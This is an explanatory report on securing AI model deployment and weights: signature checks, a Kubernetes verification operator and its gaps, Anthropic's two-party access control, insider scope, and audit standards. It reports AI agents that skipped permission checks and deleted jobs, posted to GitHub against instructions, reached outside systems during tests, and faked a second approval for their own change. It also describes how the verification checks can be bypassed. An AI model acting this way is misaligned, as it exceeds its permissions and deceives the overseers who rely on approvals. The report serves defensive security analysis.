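NVIDIA leaves it to customers to check a model's signature. Under its instructions, customers download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, all from NVIDIA's services, and then run the verification command. An attacker who controlled those services could replace all three, so a careful customer would check against a copy of the certificate obtained earlier.

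IBM offers signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. Users check the signature by hand and specify the IBM address it should come from.

Google tried automatically signing models uploaded to Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes Kaggle as a hub that has integrated the signing format but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so the signing probably didn't cover every model there. The design signs each model with the uploader's Kaggle identity, which would stop a stranger from posing as Meta but not someone who had taken over Meta's account.

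Adoption in 2026 still looks early. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the package listing for the signing software, classes that version as alpha, an early stage of development, even though OpenSSF had announced version 1.0 as stable. Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* reports that OpenSSF has also started groups on the provenance of models through their life cycle and on checking model integrity with graphics processors. The publishers above don't say how many users verify signatures. If users have to remember to check a signature, it is a process-dependent control, even when the cryptography is strong.

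### A check that Kubernetes inserts

Sigstore has a tool that automates the check in Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that starts and supervises containers on a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes starts containers in units called pods, and a pod might hold one copy of a chat model's serving program.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced this tool, the model validation operator, in June 2025. Its authors had noticed that the signing tools left it to users to enforce verification. The operator handles a new pod as follows:

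1. An engineer or a pipeline asks Kubernetes to create a pod that will load a model from shared storage.
2. Kubernetes sends the request to the operator before creating the pod.
3. If the pod has the right label, the operator adds an extra container that must finish before the serving program can start.
4. The extra container finds the settings for that part of the cluster. These give the location of the model and its signature, and the identity that should have signed it.
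5. It verifies the model. If verification succeeds, the serving program starts. If it fails, the pod doesn't start.

For a labelled pod, the infrastructure enforces verification, so the engineer doesn't need to remember to run the command and can't get the container to accept a changed file.

Kubernetes accepts the request and creates the pod before the check runs. A developer posting as font, in *Evaluate admission controller design for Kubernetes verification of models*, contrasts this with Sigstore's tool for container images, which rejects a bad request immediately. Doing the same for models would require, among other changes, a way for the checking program to access the model's files while the request is pending. Model files can be enormous, so the delay could be a problem. The difference hardly matters for safety, since an unverified model doesn't run in either case, but an engineer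 may be puzzled when Kubernetes accepts a deployment that never starts.

### Pods without the label

The operator checks only pods that carry this label:

```
validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml: "true"
```

The label must be on the pod when Kubernetes creates it. Adding it to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. If someone forgets the label, leaves it out on purpose, or copies a configuration file from before the company used the operator, the pod loads its model with no check and no error message.

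The operator checks only pods that staff have labelled, so Sigstore's statement that it ensures "only verified models are ever executed" is true only of those pods. An organisation could install the operator, see it block a tampered model in a demonstration, and still run unsigned models for users in unlabelled pods.

The design suggests several other ways for a model to escape the check:

- **Editing the settings.** Sigstore's example accepts a model signed by one Gmail address. Someone who can edit that setting could enter their own address, sign any model and start a labelled pod.
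- **Loading something else.** The extra container verifies the files at one location. A serving program could load a model from elsewhere, such as from inside its own container image or over the internet.
- **Changing the files afterwards.** The serving program reads the model from storage after the check has finished. Someone who can write to that storage could swap the files in between. If the serving program later crashes, Kubernetes can restart it inside the same pod without repeating the check, so a swapped model could load then too.

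Making the storage read-only for everyone except the release pipeline would prevent such swaps.

### A rule that covers every pod

To apply the check to every new pod in the production area, a company needs a second rule that makes Kubernetes reject any pod that would start without the verification step. Kubernetes has a built-in feature for enforcing such rules.

The rule should require both the label and the approved version of the extra container. Kubernetes applies such rules after tools like the operator have modified the request, so the rule can check whether the container is there. If the operator is out of service, Kubernetes either rejects requests or lets them through unmodified, depending on which the administrator has chosen. If it lets them through, a rule that looked only for the label would allow a correctly labelled pod to start unchecked.

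Sigstore's tool for container images already supports something similar. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, the tool normally checks only those namespaces (separate areas of a cluster, often one per team) whose administrators have opted in. An administrator can instead have it check every namespace except those marked as excluded. In the namespaces it checks, it rejects any image that matches no policy, unless an administrator has changed that setting to "warn" or "allow". Rejecting these images by default follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. However, the tool checks only the container's software, not a model that the container loads from separate storage.

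Some namespaces still need to be excluded. Sigstore warns that checking everything by default can cause problems in the namespaces where the cluster's own software runs. Databases and monitoring programs also have no model to verify, so a company would do better to keep its model servers in their own namespaces and apply the rule there. It would also need to prevent the servers' owners from excluding those namespaces, and to block pods in other namespaces from accessing model storage. Otherwise an engineer could start an unsigned model in a namespace without the rule.

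The June 2025 version of the operator supported only one set of verification settings per namespace. A team serving two models with different signers may therefore need two namespaces, the kind of inconvenience that leads people to ask for exceptions.

### Releases since June 2025

Sigstore called the first version of the operator an early proof of concept and planned several improvements, including rejecting pods before Kubernetes admits them and applying policies to a whole cluster. Red Hat, which sells OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, has since packaged the operator for its customers. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list operator version 1.0.1, the version Sigstore described in June 2025.

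Red Hat issued a newer release on 5 August 2026, and its notice, *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026), still calls the operator a "Tech Preview". Red Hat does not recommend such features for production and warns that they may be incomplete (*Chapter 2. Technology previews*). The notice says the operator verifies signatures before workloads may run, but it doesn't mention the label or say that the check now covers every pod.

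The label requirement therefore probably still applies, though a short security notice could easily omit a change to it. A customer can check in a few minutes by starting an unlabelled pod with an unsigned test model.

### A gate with three decisions

The operator can only pass or fail a model. This works when a company signs all its own models, but models from public sites often arrive with no signature or an incomplete history. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" for these cases, which would check a model, dataset or software package before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment.

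The gate takes in the item and two sets of claims about it. Training claims describe how it was made, including the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware, along with digests of the resulting files. Release claims cover what a user needs to know to run it safely, such as its file format, whether it contains custom code, the results of scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs. Signatures tie the claims to the item's digest, so nobody can attach a good model's claims to a different model.

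The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and scans the files. It can also use reports from tools that watch what a program does when it runs. It then makes one of three decisions and records the reasons:

- **Allow** admits the item.
- **Quarantine** holds it for a person to examine, typically because evidence is missing.
- **Block** refuses it.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model from a public site for fine-tuning. The model is unsigned, and its file format allows code to run when a program loads it. The gate quarantines the model and lists possible fixes, such as converting it to a safer format or supplying a signature. If the organisation has a sandbox, it can load the model there. The gate blocks the model if it starts unexpected programs or tries to contact outside machines.

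Quarantine makes the gate more practical, because blocking every unsigned model would shut out many harmless ones, and staff would soon look for a way around the rule. But it also leaves the decision to staff, and Tan and colleagues don't specify who may release an item from quarantine. If the engineer who wants the model can release it, the gate does little more than warn in the cases where the evidence is weakest.

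The paper proposes a design and reports no measurements. It describes plans to test the gate on a reconstructed attack on the PyTorch software library, a collection of malicious models from the site Hugging Face, and models with backdoors (hidden harmful behaviour that a rare input triggers). The plans also include measuring delays and false alarms. The paper acknowledges that scanning can't fully detect backdoors.

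Their planned measure of coverage could overstate how well the gate works. It counts a step of an attack as covered if at least one policy reacts to it, even if the gate quarantines a malicious model and a hurried employee then releases it. Counting the attacks that end with the model running would be more informative.

The paper also assumes that the environment can enforce the gate's checks. In Kubernetes, this takes the same work as making the operator apply to every pod, because a gate that misses unlabelled pods would leave the same gap. The paper's release claims include test results but no approval from a named safety reviewer. A company could add this approval and have the gate block any model without it, so the same check would cover both authenticity and approval.

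## Anthropic's two-party control over model weights

Signature checks can stop a company's servers from loading altered weights, but they don't stop a thief from copying the weights and running them on machines without those checks. To prevent that, a company has to limit who can read the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires any employee who needs access to get a second person's approval.

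Anthropic was already introducing two-party controls in July 2023, according to its *Frontier model security*. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, explains how they work. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The standard's security requirements aim to protect model weights from most attackers.

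### One request for access

Suppose a researcher needs to move a model's weights from one of the company's clusters to another. Under two-party control, the request goes through four steps:

1. The researcher signs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the holder's identity to the computer.
2. The researcher writes a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time the researcher makes it.
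4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

Software can enforce part of each step, and the rest depends on people:

| Step | What software can enforce | What depends on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security key | Nobody gets access with a password alone | The researcher keeps the key safe and reports its loss |
| Justification | The request contains one | It is true |
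| Authorisation | Access stays closed until another person approves | The approver understands the request and is willing to refuse it |
| Expiry | Access ends on time | The period is no longer than the task needs, and the researcher uses it only for that task |

Software enforces this control, but it only guarantees that somebody approved the request. A teammate who has the same deadline and has never seen a bad request may approve in five seconds. Anthropic doesn't say who may approve requests or how often approvers refuse them.

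Approving each request when it is made has an advantage over keeping a standing list of trusted staff, because the approver can judge a stated purpose and ask, for example, why a researcher who works on user interfaces wants the weights. Few people have access at any moment, so the security team has fewer legitimate uses to sort through when it looks for suspicious ones. Anthropic also expects the control to help when an attacker takes over one employee's account, because the attacker would still need someone else's approval.

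A researcher who copies the weights still has the copy after their access expires. For this reason Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Model weights are so large that a low limit makes them slow to copy. Anthropic doesn't publish its limits, but at a hypothetical 1 gigabyte per second, copying 2 terabytes would take about 33 minutes. At 10 megabytes per second it would take more than two days, which would give the security team time to notice and block the theft. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until copying the weights undetected became very difficult.

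### Changes to the code around the weights

An engineer who can edit the access system could remove the second approval from it. Anthropic therefore has stricter rules for changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure:

- Some changes need additional reviews.
- Every commit (a recorded change to the code) needs a cryptographic signature.
- Designated teams own the most critical parts of the code.

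A signed commit ties a change to the holder of a particular key, so an engineer can't easily make a change under a colleague's name. As with signed models, the signature shows who made the change but not whether it is safe. Code ownership is meant to bring in a reviewer who knows the code, because someone from another team might approve a one-line edit without realising that it turns off a check.

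Common repository software can refuse a change that lacks a signature or the owner's approval. Anthropic calls its signatures mandatory, which suggests that software enforces them. It is less clear whether software also blocks a change that the owning team hasn't approved, or who decides which changes need the additional reviews.

Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. For example, Claude re-reviews minor updates to a change that a person has already approved. If Claude's re-review replaced the human one, those changes would not meet SLSA's highest source level, which requires two people to agree to the final version. Anthropic says only that Claude "augments" the review, so a person may still look at the final version.

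### Exceptions and standing access

Anthropic ends its account of these controls with a list of remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and producing better figures on whether staff resolve exceptions on time. Anthropic doesn't say how many exceptions there were or which controls they affected, so outsiders can't tell whether any let an employee access model weights without a second person.

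An exception to another Anthropic safeguard lasted about eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025, the month of the ASL-3 report, until April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

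This exception lasted eleven months in a control that Anthropic considered central, and the missing log made it harder to notice. It did not involve access to weights, but a similar exception to two-party control would be most dangerous if the access also went unlogged.

Some accounts may not have needed fresh approval. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic planned in October 2024 to use two-party approval to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic reports that a security campaign begun in April had reduced the number of human and program accounts with standing access to systems that store weights or customer data. Some accounts therefore still had standing access to such systems when the campaign began, almost a year after the ASL-3 report.

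That doesn't necessarily contradict the report. Some of those accounts may have reached only customer data, or a machine that stores weights they had no permission to read. A program that serves Claude to users also has to load the weights without two people approving it each time. But whoever controls a program with this kind of access can reach the weights without making a request, so the rules for changing code matter as much as the rules for requesting access.

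As part of the campaign, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

### The insiders left out of scope

ASL-3 has a footnote that greatly changes what its protections promise. Anthropic divides insiders into two groups:

- A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights.
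- A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

ASL-3 covers the risk from basic insiders but not sophisticated ones. The names are misleading because the distinction depends on access, not skill. An expert hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider, and any engineer who may request access, even for one afternoon, counts as a sophisticated one.

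Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened it in the same month that it put ASL-3 into effect, and called the change a minor revision.

ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders matters particularly for two-party control, because everyone who can use the request system is by definition a sophisticated insider. Ordinary permissions keep out basic insiders, who can't make requests. Two-party control adds protection against people who can make requests, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole is strong enough against them.

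The control is still useful against these employees. A dishonest researcher has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and leaves a record of the request and its false reason. This would probably deter many people who might misuse access on impulse. But an organisation that wants protection from its own trusted staff shouldn't assume that ASL-3 provides it. It would have to ask how approvers are chosen, what they can see, and what happens to a researcher's copy after access expires.

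The two groups are also hard to separate in practice. ASL-3 is supposed to withstand organised criminals, who often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If that employee can request weights, an attacker the standard covers has the permissions of someone it doesn't. Two-party control works as Anthropic intended here, because the thief would also need the physical key and an approver who doesn't check with the employee.

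### Staff at the cloud providers

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies' staff don't use Anthropic's request system, so its second approver isn't told what they do. Anthropic requires the companies to have equivalent protections, including role-based access, insider threat protections and approval controls for deploying models. This requirement is a condition in an agreement between companies, like the licence between OpenAI and Microsoft, but a cloud company can enforce it with software on its own machines.

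In late 2025, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Such a team at one of the cloud companies, with a senior executive's support, would have physical access to machines that process the weights, and the critic thought a competent team could then extract them. He considered an attempt unlikely, since it would be a crime and a scandal, but objected that Anthropic had promised to withstand one.

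Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 protections extend to every cloud environment and that Anthropic had made no exceptions for particular providers. Another employee argued that people with access at the cloud companies count as insiders, so the scenario was out of scope. The critic answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that the employee's definition could include thousands of people outside Anthropic.

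The Anthropic employee then gave a narrower reading, in which sophisticated insiders are people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He didn't know why the policy referred to "systems that process" them. On his reading, a data centre worker who can touch the machine but has no permission to read the weights is in scope. He believed that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said it wasn't his decision and he didn't know all the details.

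The critic was right about the wording, at least. Anthropic didn't fix it in its Risk Report of February 2026, which kept the same definition, including "systems that process model weights". It is less clear whether a cloud company's staff could extract the weights. Defenders of the cloud companies point to hardware designed to keep even the companies' own administrators away from customers' data. The critic replied that such designs have a poor record against people with unlimited physical access. Outsiders have little evidence to settle this, because Anthropic can't publish much detail without helping attackers.

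### What changed in the 2026 policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that defines ASL-3, with a rewritten version 3. Earlier versions set goals and listed specific controls. Anthropic found the lists "overly rigid" and kept mainly the goals. In the accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap (last updated on 19 October 2026), it has since promised that its protections will be "at least as rigorous" as before, though its tools may change.

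A fixed list of controls can become outdated, and a company shouldn't have to keep a poor control just because it is on the list. But outsiders can check a list more easily than a promise of equal rigour. If Anthropic replaced the second approval with better monitoring, it could argue that it had kept its promise, even though the new control would detect misuse afterwards instead of blocking access.

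Anthropic has so far kept the approval requirement. The February report says that a second employee must approve requests for weights and other sensitive resources. It adds that only devices Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems containing weights, that privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and that the network rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations even if the credentials are valid. These restrictions mostly make stolen credentials harder to use, and an employee using an approved laptop in the office meets all of them.

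Anthropic redacted part of its footnote on the second approval, citing public safety. The August 2026 Risk Report lists the same approval among ten controls, and ai.rud.is points out that the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which. Readers therefore can't tell which descriptions are incomplete, or whether the missing caveats are harmless technical details or large exceptions. The report also states that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope, although Anthropic promised in May 2025 to keep improving its protection against them.

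Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy more favourably, as requiring protection against insiders, and notes that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect itself against people up to and including the chief executive. That would address the problem in the OpenAI case, where the chief executive reportedly claimed an exemption. The risk reports show that Anthropic hasn't reached this goal.

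### RAND's levels and OpenAI's approvals

According to Zvi, Anthropic's recommendation refers to SL4, one of five security levels that RAND has defined for model weights. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers that it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
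| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, and a company that reported "level 3 security" could mean either. SL3 covers threats from insiders, but ASL-3 excludes threats from insiders who can access the weights.

RAND also emphasises reducing access more than approving it. Its advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people authorised to access them, and hardening the interfaces through which staff use the models. Two-party approval limits when an employee has access but not how many employees may request it. The measures work best together, since an approver who receives fewer requests can examine each one more carefully.

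OpenAI has described a system similar to Anthropic's. In 2024 it said that access to storage containing model weights required approval by more than one party and expired after a set time unless renewed. It had also connected GPT-4 to the system to suggest narrower roles to employees who might otherwise request broad ones, and people checked the suggestions.

Both companies combine a second approval with automatic expiry. Neither has published how many requests it receives, what share approvers refuse, or how many accounts don't need approval, so outsiders can't tell which company's control is stronger. Anthropic has been more open about who its protections leave out, which makes it easier to criticise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) found some of Anthropic's August disclosures alarming, but had expected mistakes at least as bad and thought better of the company for revealing them.

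### AI agents that act for employees

Two-party control assumes that a person asks for access and then uses it. AI companies now do much of their work through agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by running commands. An agent can't hold a physical key, but one running under an employee's account may be able to use any access the employee has already obtained. An approver who agreed to let a researcher move some files may not know that an agent will do it, or what else the agent will do before the access expires.

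An incident in the August 2026 Risk Report shows the danger, though it didn't involve stolen weights. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor these agents, so the company found out from the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It says controls it has since added would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks.

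An instruction to an agent is a written policy. The agent may follow it nearly always, as most employees follow most rules, but the instruction can't block an action that violates it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. The model couldn't have posted if it had lacked a network connection to GitHub or credentials for posting there.

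Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after its own models got into outside organisations' computers during security tests. A third party had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it open to the internet. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on that configuration as its only defence. It now asks evaluators to tell the model what it may not do, confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, and run a monitor that can stop the test. The written instruction is still useful because a cooperative model can learn its limits from it.

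RAND treats language models' access to internal systems as an insider threat, and recommends restricting which internal services and network resources a model can reach. For weights, that would mean giving each agent an identity and permissions separate from those of the employee it works for. One way to do this is with tokens like PayPal's, which name both the user and the platform acting for the user. An employee requesting access to weights could then state that an agent would use it, and the approver could refuse the agent access but allow the employee to do the work by hand.

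The system also has to ensure that the second party is separate from the first. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent arranged what looked like someone else's approval for its own change to an open-source project. Software that only counts approving accounts would accept this. Requiring the approver to touch a physical key for each approval would make faking an approval much harder, because an agent can't physically touch the key.

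Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027. AI would search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The records would also help explain an incident like the deleted jobs. Anthropic also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

### AI as the reviewer

By February 2026, Claude was checking proposed changes to Anthropic's main codebase for common errors, obvious security flaws, and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. People also reviewed code before it entered shared codebases, though Anthropic says this covered only some research code. By August, the automated review ran on changes to infrastructure code before they took effect.

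Claude can read every line of every change at any hour and, unlike people, doesn't get bored. When Anthropic's coding agent wants to run a command that isn't on an employee's approved list, the employee usually has to allow it. Anthropic found this review weak, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and employees stop looking carefully. Most users had also set the agent to make code changes and run simple commands without asking. Someone who approves requests for model weights could become careless in the same way, although those requests are presumably rarer and more serious.

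Anthropic has tested Claude in a related role, monitoring coding agents for misaligned actions. It caught 91 per cent of 187 attacks in one set and 98 per cent of 46 in another. These results are encouraging, but the attacks were simulated and the tests didn't cover the review of code changes. The monitor also raised about 10,000 alerts a week. AI filtered these further and a researcher then read around 20 transcripts, so software made almost all the decisions about what deserved attention.

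People can also overrule a correct warning. Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks called training environments. Its automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms. Anthropic says the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have as a result, and it is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

Claude's review shouldn't count as the second party's approval when Claude also wrote the change. Two copies of the same model can share a blind spot, and both might have any harmful tendency that training gave the model. Such a review is closer to self-approval than to separation of duties. A safer rule would let Claude block a change but require a person's approval to release it. It would also require a second person to overrule Claude on code that controls access to weights. Anthropic hasn't said whether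 its repositories enforce such a rule.

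## What auditors test and what AI laws require

An outsider checking whether Anthropic's software blocks a code change that only Claude has approved would have to decide what evidence to accept. That evidence could range from an engineer's word to a test in which someone tries to make such a change and the software blocks it. Financial auditors follow written rules about evidence because they have to judge whether a company's controls over its accounts work.

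In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules. Its *AS 2201* (2007) explains how to audit those controls, including automated ones like Google's Sarbanes-Oxley checks. The standard is about accounts, but most of its reasoning applies equally well to a rule about releasing models.

### Design and operation

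An auditor tests a control's design by checking whether it would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. The auditor tests its operation by checking whether it works that way in practice and whether the people performing it have that authority and competence.

Suppose a company relies on SageMaker's approval status to keep rejected models away from users. An engineer can still deploy a rejected model's file directly, so the control has a deficiency in design, even if every reviewer does perfect work. If the company blocks direct deployment but its reviewers approve models without opening the test results, the control has a deficiency in operation.

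Auditors' tests of design and operation don't separate controls enforced by software from controls that depend on staff. The test of design assumes that people follow the procedure, so a rule that depends entirely on staff can pass it. If staff then follow the rule all year, it can pass the test of operation too. The OpenAI and Microsoft safety board, for example, might have passed both in a year when everyone brought their models to it. A clean audit report therefore doesn't establish that software would have stopped someone who broke the rule.

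The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, a company that has never released an unreviewed model may have a good control, or it may have been lucky. The severity of a deficiency also doesn't depend on whether anything went wrong. In Murati's account, the model did go to the safety board, but an auditor would still fault the control because a chief executive's word could have kept the model from the board.

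Auditors also have to consider whether managers can override a control. According to the standard, improper override or collusion between employees can defeat any system of internal control.

### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Inquiry, which means asking staff.
2. Observation, which means watching them work.
3. Inspection of documents.
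4. Re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again.

Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works.

NIST has a similar scheme for security, and *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) is its guide to assessing whether an organisation has put security controls into effect. NIST's glossary entry *assessment method* lists three methods: examine, interview and test. Assessors examine things such as policies, system designs and records, and they interview people to understand something or find evidence. NIST's *Test* defines testing as exercising the thing under assessment "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior".

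NIST's guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, also distinguishes between the kinds of things an assessor may examine. According to an unofficial copy, "mechanisms" are safeguards in hardware, software or firmware, while "activities" are protective actions that involve people. An assessor who records which of these applies the rule has mostly classified the control as enforced by software or dependent on staff.

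Interviews can't establish whether software enforces a rule or the rule depends on staff. Suppose two companies both require a safety sign-off before any model goes live. At company A, staff know the rule and follow it, while at company B, the servers check for the sign-off.

| What the auditor does | Result at company A | Result at company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks an engineer whether an unreviewed model could go live | "No, that can't happen" | "No, that can't happen" |
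| Watches a release | The engineer gets a sign-off first | The engineer gets a sign-off first |
| Reads the policy and the records of 25 releases | All 25 have a sign-off | All 25 have a sign-off |
| Tries to release a harmless test model without a sign-off | The model starts | The server returns an error |

Both engineers are honest. The engineer at company A has never seen anyone break the rule and takes "can't" to mean "isn't allowed to". The engineer at company B may never have seen the error message, because she always had a sign-off. It would help to ask what the error looks like or who can override it, but the auditor could use the answers only to decide where to look next.

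The PCAOB recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same documents and systems as the staff and asking them probing questions. For a model, this could mean following one version from the training run to live service. A walkthrough is a good way to find steps that nobody mentioned. But the auditor normally follows a release that staff carried out properly, so the walkthrough doesn't test whether the server at company B would block an improper one.

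An auditor can also tell the two companies apart by reading their servers' code and settings. The auditor then has to confirm that the servers run that code with those settings, just as someone reading Grok's published prompts had to confirm that they matched the live ones.

The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. If an auditor tries to start an unapproved test model and it runs, the auditor knows that the servers don't enforce the approval rule, at least by that route. If the server refuses, the auditor knows only that it blocked one kind of request by one route.

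### Why one test of software can stand for many

A reviewer may check more carefully on some days than on others, but a program makes the same comparison each time. The PCAOB therefore expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on an individual, provided that the company's general controls over its computer systems work.

This allows a shortcut that the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The auditor tests the automated control and treats the result as a baseline. In later years the auditor can rely on that baseline without repeating the test, if two conditions hold:

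- The company has effective controls over changes to programs, access to programs and computer operations, and the auditor keeps testing those.
- The auditor verifies that the automated control hasn't changed since the baseline.

For a deployment check, auditors therefore focus less on the approvals and more on who can edit the check. If any engineer can edit it and restore it the next day, a successful test afterward is weak evidence that the check worked for the rest of the year.

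The program may also depend on data stored elsewhere. The PCAOB gives the example of software that calculates interest from a table of rates, which produces wrong results if somebody alters the table. For AI models, such data includes the list of approved models, the identities whose signatures a server accepts, and the setting that determines whether Azure denies an unlisted model or only reports it. An auditor who confirmed that Microsoft's software was the same as last year, but not that the customer's setting was still "Deny", could rely on a control that no longer blocked unlisted models.

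The PCAOB says benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software that the vendor doesn't let customers modify. That advice dates from 2007 and fits a cloud service less well, because the vendor can update the service without the customer noticing.

Even an unchanged program needs a new baseline after a while. The PCAOB describes a control designed for an account with only positive amounts, which stops being effective when negative amounts appear. Similarly, a check designed for models whose weights are all in one file may miss an adapter, a small extra file of fine-tuned weights that the server loads alongside the main one.

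Benchmarking doesn't cover a reviewer's decision to sign off or a developer's decision to use the emergency override, so an auditor has to examine those separately.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Staff can make a mistake on any manual approval, even if the previous ones were correct, so auditors usually test a sample of approvals. A common sample size is 25 for a control that staff perform often.

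Let p be the true share of releases without a proper sign-off. If the auditor chooses releases at random from a large number, the chance that all 25 turn out to be fine is (1 − p)^25. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

If an auditor checks 25 releases and finds an approval for each, up to about 11% of all releases could still lack one. At a company that makes 1,000 releases a year, that would be about 110 releases without a sign-off. The real number may well be zero, but the sample can't show that. The auditor would need 59 releases without an exception to get the limit below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

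The formula overstates the possible exception rate when there are few releases. If a company made only 40 releases in the year and the auditor checked 25 of them, a clean sample would rule out three or more exceptions at the same confidence. It would not rule out two, because a random sample of 25 would miss both about 13% of the time. With so few releases, it makes more sense to check them all.

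The PCAOB says an individual control doesn't necessarily have to operate "without any deviation to be considered effective". That tolerance is reasonable for invoice approvals, where a few missing signatures rarely make the accounts materially wrong. It is much less reassuring for access to model weights, because a single unapproved copy could be the theft the control was meant to prevent.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from a complete list of releases. If the auditor picks 25 approval forms from a folder, all 25 will be for releases that somebody submitted for approval. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India would not have been in the folder. The auditor has to start from a record of what the servers ran and look for the approval for each item.

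Deliberate bypasses are also hard to catch by sampling, because they tend to be rare and concentrated in releases that somebody powerful wanted quickly. A random sample of 25 releases will probably miss a single bypass. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, which helps a little. But a server that blocks unapproved releases protects against bypasses far better than a larger sample does.

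### What NIST's catalogue asks for

Two entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls directly concern who can deploy or change a model. One of them, access enforcement (AC-3), requires an organisation to "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources". NIST distinguishes logical access controls, which are implemented within the system, from physical ones such as locks, so a written policy alone would not satisfy AC-3.

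But AC-3 only requires software to enforce the access rules the organisation has approved. If those rules let every engineer deploy any model, the software can meet AC-3 without checking for a safety sign-off.

Access restrictions for change, or CM-5, is closer to the rule about releases. It requires organisations to "define, document, approve, and enforce" restrictions on who may change a system. The base control doesn't specify what must enforce them, but an enhancement, CM-5(1), requires automated mechanisms that enforce the restrictions and produce audit records.

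Third-party guides suggest that an organisation can meet NIST's moderate baseline for CM-5 without automating its enforcement. STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* lists the base control in all three of NIST's security baselines, while Open Security Architecture places the automated enhancement in the high one. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, includes automated enforcement at its moderate level as well as its high one, according to another third-party guide, myctrl.tools' *Access Restrictions for Change*.

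Several optional enhancements match controls that AI companies already use:

- **Dual authorisation for changes, CM-5(4).** Two qualified people have to approve a change, and both need the skill to tell whether it correctly implements what the organisation agreed to. A teammate who approves without reading would not meet this. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.
- **Limited privileges in production, CM-5(5).** The organisation restricts who can change live systems and reviews those permissions at an interval it chooses.
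- **Authorised software only, CM-7(5).** The system denies every program except those on a list. NIST suggests verifying programs by digital signature before they run or when the system starts, which is close to Google's deployment check.
- **Verification after changes, CM-4(2).** After changing a system, the organisation checks that the affected controls still work.

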